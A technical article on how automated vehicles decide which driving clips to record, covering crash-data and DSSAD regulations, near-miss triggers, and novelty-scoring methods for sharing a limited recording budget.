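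A novel condition inside the ODD doesn't by itself produce a log entry. If the car steers gently around a mattress on a dry, bright freeway, automated driving stays on, no fallback begins and there is no collision. This follows from the recorder's purpose. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes a dataset for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents, and an encounter that ends well is neither an incident nor an obvious lapse in performance.

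In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader trigger based on time to collision, which would have recorded close encounters as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal and a paper from industry associations on the same idea. The summaries of the final amendments don't mention the trigger, so it probably was not adopted. Even this trigger would have missed the mattress if the car had not detected it.

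The rules for recording ODD exits are also unfinished. A British paper from September 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, sets out three options for what one class of automated driving feature should record after leaving its ODD. For a developer looking for novel conditions, this later data may matter more than a record of the exit, because it shows how the system behaves in the minutes afterwards, under conditions nobody has approved it for.

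### Thresholds that only a crash can reach

The new rules partly build on an older device, the event data recorder (EDR), which usually sits in the airbag controller and saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the British research company TRL, describes the US version. An event starts when one of several conditions holds, including these:

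- The car's forward speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, an average of about 1.1 g.
- Its sideways speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h within 5 milliseconds, or about 4.5 g.
- An airbag or another restraint that can't be reset activates.

China uses the same forward threshold. Braking can't normally reach it, because even braking at 1 g changes the speed by only 0.7 km/h in 20 milliseconds. An EDR with these thresholds should have very few false triggers from ordinary driving, but it also doesn't record any near-collision in which the driver or the software braked in time.

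It can even miss a collision. If a three-tonne shuttle traveling at 15 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries the person along, conservation of momentum gives a loss of speed of

15 × 75 / (3,000 + 75) ≈ 0.4 km/h

That is half the threshold, however short the impact. Chapman therefore warns that recall drops sharply for less severe events, and lists pedestrian-impact sensors as possible triggers.

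Some manufacturers go beyond the legal minimum. Chapman reports added triggers for extreme closing speeds, and camera images in recent models from Toyota and General Motors. By contrast, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers EDRs in cars and vans, excludes the location, date and time, so a developer who found something odd in a record couldn't use it to look up the weather or the road.

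Regulators may soon add to these triggers. UNECE's *UN R160*, a proposal that a working party discussed in April 2026, would add data on emergency braking and on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the August version includes a separate trigger for an emergency-braking demand. This would record near-collisions that end without contact, as well as the braking system's mistakes, which Gong and Wang found to be common in city buses. Under the proposed dates, countries would have to keep accepting approvals under the older rules until at least September 2031.

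### The dispute over trucks and buses

Heavy vehicles have their own EDR rules, UN Regulation No. 169, whose triggers react to much more than crashes. Eight weeks before the June vote, OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, objected to using these triggers to start a DSSAD time series. Their paper, *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), accepts one trigger, a detected collision, but rejects sudden deceleration, the last stop and the activation of safety systems as unreliable signs of a crash.

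Part of their argument is that the periods these triggers record may not come immediately before, during or after the crash. For example, a truck driver might brush a cyclist without noticing and stop in a parking lot ten minutes later. A recording around the stop would not show the collision.

They also argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle has to store for several months. How much this matters depends on how often trucks cross the threshold. A truck that crossed it once every working day would make about 130 recordings in six months. At 14 seconds each, that is only half an hour of images per camera, which is a small amount to store. If the truck crossed it ten times a day, the total would be five hours, nearly all of it ordinary braking, and a recorder with too little space would have to overwrite recordings of old crashes or fail to save new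 ones.

As an alternative, the associations propose airbag activation for vehicles with airbags, or a new independent trigger, alongside the detected collision. In January, CLEPA and OICA's *DSSAD* (2026) had sought to clarify the trigger for vehicles with airbags.

The objection did not change the June text, as far as the record shows. A status report of 13 May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names three accepted proposals, and the objectors' proposal is not among them. But the group put the DSSAD on its list of provisions that need amendment or improvement. A separate group on EDRs will consider the sensitivity of triggers in its next phase, with a proposal planned for April 2027.

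The associations are probably right about crashes. Even in cars, most recordings triggered by braking in the SHRP 2 study showed nothing relevant to safety. But sudden deceleration is one of the few triggers in the dispute that could fire without a collision, so it could help find novel conditions. If regulators replaced it with airbag activation, a truck's recorder would no longer have to save the clip when the truck braked hard for an unfamiliar obstacle and stopped in time. The choice depends on whether the recorder should only explain crashes or also help prevent them.

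### TRL's case for recording near-misses

In a report that TRL wrote for the UK Department for Transport, Chapman wanted low-speed automated vehicles to use both lagging and leading measures. Lagging measures record harm that has occurred, using signals such as airbag deployment, rollover and impacts on the vehicle's body. They also include unplanned ODD exits and emergency stops by passengers. Leading measures record signs that harm could occur. Chapman expects lagging measures to have high precision but find few events, and leading measures to have higher recall but many more false triggers. Precision and recall here refer to detecting risky events, not novel ones.

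Chapman recommends using both kinds and lists six types of leading measure. The last column applies them to a mattress that the vehicle steers around:

| Leading measure | Example | Would it record the mattress? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-envelope violation | time to collision below a limit | only if the vehicle detects it and comes close |
| Rule infraction | crossing double white lines | only if the detour breaks a rule |
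| Unusual driving | atypical braking or swerving | only if the maneuver is abrupt |
| Perception risk | uncertain classification, sensor error | if the model is uncertain |
| Feedback from people | a complaint by a passenger or road user | if somebody reports it |
| Vehicle warning | anti-lock braking, impact on the battery | only if the vehicle skids or hits it |

Perception risk is the closest of these triggers to one that detects novelty, and it is the only one that could fire when the vehicle drives smoothly past something unusual and nobody notices. Like other uncertainty triggers, it would still miss errors that the perception system makes with high confidence.

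The proposal doesn't offer one threshold for all vehicles. Chapman notes that limits for measures such as time to collision vary with the vehicle, country and road type, and that setting a threshold for unusual driving would require studying how the particular vehicle normally drives. Each leading measure also needs an analysis of its true and false positives before its data are useful. Chapman recommends separate triggers for an ODD exit and the emergency maneuver that should follow, so that investigators can measure the delay between them. The UN recorder could support the same check because it time-stamps both events.

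### Aircraft: continuous data, but no pictures

Aviation rules require continuous recording, which avoids the choice of trigger. Chapman describes flight data recorders, which are mandatory on aircraft with more than 20 seats and store at least 88 parameters in a loop of more than 17 hours. The parameters include position, control inputs, autopilot settings and warnings. A novel condition is therefore recorded even if it causes no accident, at least through its effect on these parameters. But the recorder later overwrites the data unless there was a safety event or a warning, or the pilot asked to keep it. Many aircraft have a button for this, which lets a person mark something that no automatic rule would detect.

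Most commercial aircraft also carry a quick access recorder, which the law doesn't require. It sends its data to the operator after landing, for maintenance and safety analysis. This recorder is closer to what a developer needs, but neither recorder normally keeps camera or radar data. If a strip of tape blurred the camera of a machine-learned landing aid, as in the DLR flights, an investigator could see at most what the aircraft did afterwards.

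The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more advanced automation to a later document. One of its use cases is a camera-based landing guidance system. The paper treats the ODD as a basic concept for data-driven systems and has a section on explaining a system's behavior after operation. Such an explanation requires a record of the model's inputs and outputs, which the 88 standard parameters do not guarantee.

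The paper is not binding. EASA calls it an early view of what applicants can expect, and can apply parts of it to individual certification projects. Formal rules are to follow in a later phase of its AI program. Whether a novel condition inside the ODD would be recorded therefore depends on what the applicant and EASA agree on for that project, and an ODD monitor alone would not be enough to record it.

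### The wider duty to monitor

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale, a duty that covers more than the recorder. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety-performance data every year. A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences.

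These summaries describe no required method for finding problems below those thresholds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation mandates no specific technology and sets no quantitative performance requirements. The session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that both rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests. A manufacturer can therefore use disagreement, uncertainty or out-of-distribution triggers in its monitoring, but it could also argue that hard braking and customer complaints are enough.

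This freedom makes sense while nobody knows which trigger works best, and a legal threshold for an out-of-distribution score would be obsolete after the next software update. But the freedom also makes manufacturers hard to compare. A company with sensitive triggers will find more problems than one that records only crashes, and may report more. An authority would have to know each company's triggers and thresholds to interpret its reported figures, and preferably also how often problems appeared in a random sample of its driving.

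Bennett Jones also notes that the framework assumes the vehicle does not change its driving by learning in real time. That makes recordings more important, because the model can improve only after the developer collects a clip, retrains the model and sends out an update. The assumption should not prevent a trigger from adapting to what the fleet has already saved, since this changes only what the car stores.

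A new UN group will take over both the DSSAD and the monitoring rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its first meeting is on 7–11 December 2026 in The Hague, and its deadline for proposals is January 2029. Its work list includes leading measures. In October, the European Commission presented a test of two candidates on SHRP 2 data, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In separating crashes from normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead had an ROC area of 0.883 and time to collision had one of 0.832. Those are good results for recognizing crashes, but the near-crashes would be a better test because a leading measure has to give a warning even when no crash follows. Neither measure detects novelty, so a car that passes an unfamiliar object with plenty of room would score as normal on both.

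## How should several triggers share one recording budget?

A manufacturer's triggers all share one recording budget because their clips use the same storage, mobile connection and reviewers. How engineers combine the triggers matters as much as which ones they choose. In the example below, one way of combining two triggers records about 70 times as many ordinary clips as the other.

### Any-of rules and cascades

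An any-of rule saves a clip when at least one trigger fires. In a cascade, a trigger that needs little computation checks every clip and passes those it flags to a stricter trigger. The recorder saves a clip only if both fire.

Suppose trigger A has 95% recall and a 5% false-trigger rate, while trigger B has 85% recall and a 2% false-trigger rate. If their errors are independent, the any-of rule gives

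recall = 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 99%

false-trigger rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%

and the cascade gives

recall = 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81%

false-trigger rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

For the example car, with its 720 clips a day and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Rule | Recall | Ordinary clips saved a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 36 | 0.2% |
| B alone | 85% | 14 | 0.4% |
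| Any-of | 99% | 50 | 0.1% |
| Cascade | 81% | 0.7 | 7.5% |

The any-of rule roughly adds the false-trigger rates, while the cascade multiplies them. Only the cascade fits a budget of two clips a day.

Real errors are rarely independent. Low sun, for example, might set off both triggers. The cascade's recall must lie between 80% and 85% however the errors are related, but its false-trigger rate could be from zero to 2%. If B fired on 20% of the ordinary clips that A flags, instead of 2%, the cascade would save about seven ordinary clips a day. Engineers should therefore measure the second trigger's false-trigger rate on clips that the first has flagged, not on driving in general.

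The cascade keeps most of its recall here only because both triggers find nearly all novel conditions. Triggers from different families usually don't. If a braking trigger and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score each found 30% of the novel conditions, and never the same ones, the any-of rule would find 60% and the cascade none. A cascade is therefore best for two stages that look for the same thing, such as a braking threshold followed by a classifier that examines the whole braking curve. An any-of rule can then join the cascades from different families:

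T = (A₁ AND A₂) OR (B₁ AND B₂)

A cascade also saves computation, because the second stage examines only about 36 clips a day instead of 720. The first stage has to keep up with the ring buffer, but once it has copied a clip to local storage, the second stage can spend several minutes on it or wait until the car is parked.

### Choosing triggers by the events they add

A trigger's value depends on which others the car already has. Suppose a test with continuous recording contains 100 novel events, and each of three triggers uses one clip a day:

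| Trigger | Events found | Events the OOD score missed |
|---|---|---|
| OOD score | 40 | – |
| Uncertainty | 35 | 5 |
| Hard braking | 15 | 12 |

Uncertainty is the second-best trigger by itself, but adding it to the OOD score brings the total to only 45 events. Adding hard braking brings it to 52, because hard braking catches more of the events the OOD score misses. The noisy yaw-rate trigger in the 100-Car study was worth keeping for the same reason. Five triggers have only 31 possible combinations, so an engineer can check them all.

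This comparison is possible after deployment only if the recorder logs every trigger that fired during a clip. If it logs only the first, the event will be attributed to a fast trigger even when a slower one would also have detected it.

The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If the least promising clips from the OOD trigger have a 0.1% chance of being novel and those from the braking trigger have a 0.5% chance, the engineer should raise the OOD threshold and lower the braking threshold. The engineer has divided the budget well when the least promising clips from every trigger are about equally likely to be novel.

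### Caps and replacement

A cap limits how many clips one source can save in a given time. A cap per trigger keeps the OOD score from using up the whole budget on a foggy day. A cap per vehicle limits how many clips a faulty sensor can trigger, like the one that probably caused most of the yaw triggers in the 100-Car study. With only two clips a day, a weekly cap works better than a daily one. For example, each trigger could be limited to five of the week's 14 clips.

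With a simple cap, the recorder keeps whichever clips come first. If five mildly unusual clips use up a trigger's share on Monday, the recorder loses a much stranger one on Thursday. To avoid this, it can save clips provisionally and replace the least valuable one whenever a better one arrives.

Yao and Atkins tested a replacement rule of this kind on a simulated highway drive of 3 hours and 12 minutes. Their recorder compressed low-value frames more heavily, which reduced the images from about 21.4 GB to 1.8 GB. They compared deleting the lowest-value stretch of driving when storage was full with deleting the oldest, using the same compression. With a limit of 500 MB, the two rules kept these frames:

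| Type of frame | In the drive | Kept when deleting the lowest value | Kept when deleting the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in that came dangerously close | 541 | 541 | 113 |
| Other cut-in | 2,955 | 1,182 | 738 |
| Hard braking | 5,865 | 1,599 | 1,719 |
| Ordinary | 106,230 | 21,135 | 31,207 |

The advantage was smaller with 1,500 MB, at 541 dangerous cut-in frames against 456. The value-based rule kept fewer hard-braking frames at 500 MB because some cut-ins had higher values. The engineers who assign the values therefore decide how the triggers share the storage.

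A value-based recorder can compress valuable frames while keeping the objects in them detectable. On the dangerous cut-ins, an object detector's results on the compressed frames matched those on the original images with an average precision of 0.80. Compressing every frame equally gave 0.67 and took up a third more space. On ordinary frames, equal compression did better, scoring 0.68 against 0.47 for the value-based recorder. This is a problem for finding novelty, because the recorder recognized only four types of event, all defined in advance. If the car passed a mattress smoothly, the recorder would treat the frame as ordinary, compress it heavily and delete it early.

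A common queue also needs a common scale, because braking at 0.6 g can't be compared directly with a Mahalanobis distance of 5. One solution is to convert each score into its rarity, as Yao and Atkins do for events. If 1 ordinary clip in 1,000 reaches that braking level and 1 in 5,000 reaches that distance, their rarity scores are log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 and log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3. But a rare reading can be worthless, such as one caused by a sensor fault that occurs once a month. Once reviewers have checked enough clips, the estimated probability that a clip is novel is a better scale.

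### Updating the reference while driving

Caps limit repetition from one trigger, but they don't take account of what the clips show, so a fixed OOD trigger can still fill its share with the same delivery robot. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, describe a recorder that updates its own reference as the car drives. For each sample, it computes a feature vector z and updates a count n, a mean μ and a covariance Σ:

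- n ← n + 1
- δ = z − μ
- μ ← μ + δ/n
- C ← C + δ(z − μ)ᵀ, using the new mean
- Σ = C/(n − 1)

The car only has to store n, μ and C, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the drive. The recorder then computes d, the Mahalanobis distance of z from the mean, and saves the sample with probability

P(record) = 1 − κ × exp(−d²/2)

The factor κ rises from 0 to 1 during a warm-up period, so the recorder saves nearly everything at first. After the warm-up, the probability of saving is 1 − exp(−d²/2).

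Suppose the only feature is the number of vehicles in the image, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4:

| Vehicles in the image | d | Chance of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 13 | 1 | 39% |
| 17 | 2 | 86% |
| 0 | 2.25 | 92% |

An empty road is more likely to be recorded here than a crowded one with 17 vehicles. That makes sense for balancing a dataset, but an empty road is not very novel.

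The researchers tried the method on one 20-minute drive, again using the number of vehicles per image, counted by an object detector, as the only feature. The recorder kept 817 of 1,356 images, which saved 39.8% of the storage. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.73 to 0.541, a 25.9% improvement in balance, which here meant only that the images were spread more evenly over different numbers of vehicles. The researchers did not train a model on the selected images or test whether the recorder found anything novel.

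Sixty percent is also far more than a car with a small budget can save. If the feature follows a bell curve, the formula records an average of 29% of samples after warm-up, so a long warm-up may explain part of the difference. Even 29% is about a hundred times the example car's budget. The car would have to scale down the probabilities or use them to rank clips for the queue.

### Where the running average fails

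The formula becomes less selective as the number of features grows. For bell-shaped data with k features, the average of exp(−d²/2) is 2^(−k/2), so after warm-up the recorder saves this share of samples:

average share recorded = 1 − 2^(−k/2)

The formula predicts that the recorder will keep 50% of samples with two features, 97% with ten and 99.9% with twenty. In a simulated test with two features, the recorder kept 3,353 of 6,000 points, or 56%, which fits the formula if the warm-up accounts for the excess over 50%. A typical image network produces hundreds or thousands of features, so practically every sample has a recording probability near 1, because few samples are close to average in every feature at once.

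Reis and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, designed to spread the saved points evenly over a region with a chosen radius r:

P(record) = exp((d² − r²)/2) if d ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

It kept only 877 of the 6,000 points and came much closer to an even spread. But it discards everything outside the region. With r = 3, a sample at a distance of 2.9 has a 74% chance of being saved, while one at 3.1 has none. The researchers acknowledge that the discarded points may be valuable, and for a developer looking for novel conditions, they are probably the most valuable.

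A trigger can also miss slow changes. Suppose a camera's contrast falls at a steady rate from the first day. The running mean falls at half that rate, and the standard deviation grows with the decline. Apart from random variation, the latest image is therefore never more than √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations from the mean, so a trigger with a threshold of 3 would not fire however poor the contrast became.

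Every sample updates the mean and covariance, even if the recorder doesn't save it. The method therefore compares each new sample with what the car has encountered rather than with the recordings the developer has. A delivery robot that appears every day could stop registering as unusual before the recorder has saved a clip of it.

### Updating only from what was saved

Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, avoid this problem by updating the reference only when the recorder saves an image. The recorder cuts each detected object out of the image, resizes it to 64 by 64 pixels and computes 2,560 features. If d² exceeds a fixed threshold, it saves the image and adds the object to the mean and covariance. An unsaved object stays unfamiliar and can still be saved the next time it appears. In a fleet, the recorder should also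 wait until a clip has reached the developer before counting it as known, because the queue may delete the clip first.

The fixed threshold also works with many features, because engineers can set it above the typical d² for their data. With 2,560 normally distributed features, a typical d² is about 2,560. The tests used thresholds from 2,500 to 30,000.

The researchers tested the score on 8,164 images of German traffic signs, shuffled and copied up to 16 times to imitate repetitive driving. In one run, the recorder kept the first 78 images and none from the 52,984th onward. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the selected images and compared it with classifiers trained on random selections of the same size.

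When the dataset contained no copies, discarding 10% of the images raised the classifier's accuracy on test images from 42% to 44%. With eight copies of each image, accuracy held up or improved even when the recorder discarded over 90% of them, which is less impressive than it sounds because seven eighths of the images were duplicates. Random selections gave lower average accuracy and less consistent results. The best training set was always about 80% of the size of the original dataset, and accuracy fell sharply when the filter was much stricter. The gains may not carry over to a production model because the classifier was very simple and its accuracy was low.

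Balance kept improving even as the dataset became too small. With four copies of each image, the strictest setting discarded 99.5% of the images, leaving about 170 for more than 40 types of sign. This was the most balanced selection of all, with 6 times as many images of the most common sign as of the rarest, compared with 13 times in the full dataset. A developer should therefore check any gain in balance by training a model on the selected data.

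The method is fast enough for a car if the object images are small. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, it processed 32 frames a second, even with 64 novel objects in each frame. When the object images were resized to 256 by 256 pixels, a single covariance update took more than eight seconds.

### A reference that stays anchored

*Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection* (Lindberg, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared frozen and updated references on European road images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. Lindberg trained an object detector on 2,000 images of cities by day and computed 2,048 features for each image. The threshold was the distance that 20% of these images exceeded. Lindberg then ran the other 87,972 images through the filter, starting with daytime city streets and moving to night, highways and country roads. The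 detector continued training on the images that the filter accepted.

With a frozen reference, the filter accepted 77% of the images on average and nearly all of those taken at night. A recorder that behaved this way would exhaust its budget. Novelty explains only part of the excess, because acceptance had already passed 80% during the first block, which showed city streets by day. Lindberg had set the threshold on the same 2,000 images used to fit the reference, which were too few to determine the covariance of 2,048 features. New images of the same kind would therefore tend to score higher than those 2,000. Setting the threshold on separate images would avoid this error.

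The updated filter refreshed its reference after every 1,600 accepted images. At each refresh, the software:

- replaced the network that computed the features with the latest version of the detector
- recomputed the features of the original 2,000 images and of up to 1,500 accepted ones
- fitted a new mean and covariance and reset the threshold.

The four main versions accepted roughly 21% to 27% of the images, close to the 20% target. At sharp changes, such as from day to twilight, acceptance rose to between 50% and 80%, then fell as the reference came to include the new images. It stayed above 10% even in long, uniform stretches because the threshold always lets through a fixed share of familiar images, so a recorder with this rule uses some of its budget even when nothing new has happened.

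Lindberg kept the original 2,000 images in the reference as an anchor. Without them, the reference follows whatever the filter has recently accepted, so the meaning of "novel" keeps changing. The anchor doesn't fully prevent slow drift, because accepted images with poor contrast still enter the reference. A recorder could also measure the distance from the original images alone and report when the weekly average of that distance rises.

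It also matters which accepted images are remembered. A sliding window keeps the most recent 1,500. A reservoir keeps the same number, chosen at random from everything accepted so far, so after 15,000 accepted images, each has a 10% chance of being in it. After a long winter, a car with a sliding window might treat green fields as new again, while a car with a reservoir would still have some summer images to compare them with. In the second half of Lindberg's test, the reservoir versions accepted fewer images than the window versions.

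Lindberg compared each filter with random selection at nearly the same acceptance rate, which separates the benefit of choosing well from that of having more data. Detection improved modestly. The clearer benefit was that the filter reliably prioritized conditions that were rare in the reference. The dataset consists of individually chosen images rather than continuous video, so the test doesn't show how well the filter removes near-identical frames.

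Lindberg also simulated four vehicles that shared one reference. A server took 375 accepted images from each, so a vehicle on familiar city streets could not dominate the reference by sending more. In a real fleet, a shared reference would let a car skip a type of delivery robot it had never encountered if other cars had already sent enough clips of it. It would also reduce the number of similar clips on the first day of snow if the server updated the reference within hours.

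### Choosing a varied set of clips

Even with an up-to-date reference, the highest scores may all come from the same event. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for small satellites, which have little storage and only brief contact with the ground. Its method flags images on which a model is uncertain, then chooses a varied subset to send down for labeling.

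The method represents each image i by a vector Lᵢ that describes how labeling it would change the model. It then looks for weights cᵢ, most of them zero, that minimize

‖Σ Lᵢ − Σ cᵢLᵢ‖²

The first sum is the effect of labeling every image, and the second is the effect of labeling the chosen ones. The weights must be zero or positive and preserve the total length of the vectors.

Suppose two clips of the same fog bank both have the vector (9, 0), a clip of a fallen tree has (0, 7), and the car can send two clips. The method can choose one fog clip with a weight of 2 and the tree clip with a weight of 1. Their weighted sum is (18, 7), the same as the sum of all three vectors, so the second fog clip is redundant. Choosing the longest vectors would instead select both fog clips and leave out the tree.

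The researchers tested the method on a model that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a camera image. They trained the model on 300 simulated images with empty space in the background. The test had 100 batches of 20 images. Some images had lens flare or the Earth in the background, and the number of faulty pixels grew as the test went on. After each batch, they retrained the model on the images the method selected.

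For the same labeling budget, choosing the most uncertain images worked better than choosing at random, and the varied selection worked better still. With only half of the images labeled, it performed about as well as labeling all of them. It used the whole budget when that was 10% to 25%, but with larger budgets it stopped at 60% or less because further images added little.

These results support choosing for variety, but they come from much easier conditions than a car faces. Half of all images is a generous share, the images were simulated, and the labels arrived before the next batch. At the end of each day, a car could use the method to pick two clips from its provisional queue. The method could only choose among clips that some trigger had already saved, so it could not recover a condition that every trigger missed.

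### Changing triggers after deployment

The best set of triggers changes as traffic and the dataset change. Reis and colleagues note that new types of vehicle and small electric scooters can make an existing dataset less relevant. A tire classifier stops being useful once the developer has enough recordings of tires. Engineers therefore need to be able to add, adjust and remove triggers remotely, as Rivian does.

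In their April 2026 test on 35 road images, Reis and colleagues compared three ways of handling an engineer's written request. In the first, a language model turned the request into a trigger using a small rule language with fixed building blocks such as "detect", "count" and "distance". In the second, it wrote ordinary program code. In the third, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, answered the request directly for each image. These are the results for 14 requests:

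| Method | Recall | Consistency of two attempts | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule language | 0.66 | 0.97 | lowest |
| Program code | 0.76 | 0.39 | higher |
| Vision-language model | 0.75 | – | highest |

Consistency here means how similar the text was when the model wrote the same trigger twice, with 1 meaning identical. The gap was much smaller, at 0.92 against 0.80, on a measure closer to meaning. Consistent rules are easier for engineers to check, but a rule can be consistently wrong. The rule language found fewer of the requested images, although the test was so small that the difference could be chance.

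The vision-language model needs a separate run for each request, so its computing load grows with every trigger. It would be better suited to the second stage of a cascade, where it would examine only a few dozen clips a day. With the rule language, engineers can add or remove one trigger without changing the others. A supervising program on board schedules the triggers and can limit the computing power they use.

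Despite that independence, triggers share one budget, so a new trigger can crowd out all the others. A request for "more than 5 cars" would match much of any city drive, even though it may sound selective. In the example fleet of 10,000 cars, which produces 7.2 million clips a day, even a false-trigger rate of 0.3% would select more than 21,000 ordinary clips a day, slightly more than the whole fleet can save. Before a new trigger records anything, the developer should run it for a week in a mode that only logs how often it fires and which other triggers fire at the same time. Each saved clip should also include the trigger's version number. Otherwise, reviewers may combine clips from two different versions of a trigger in one precision figure.
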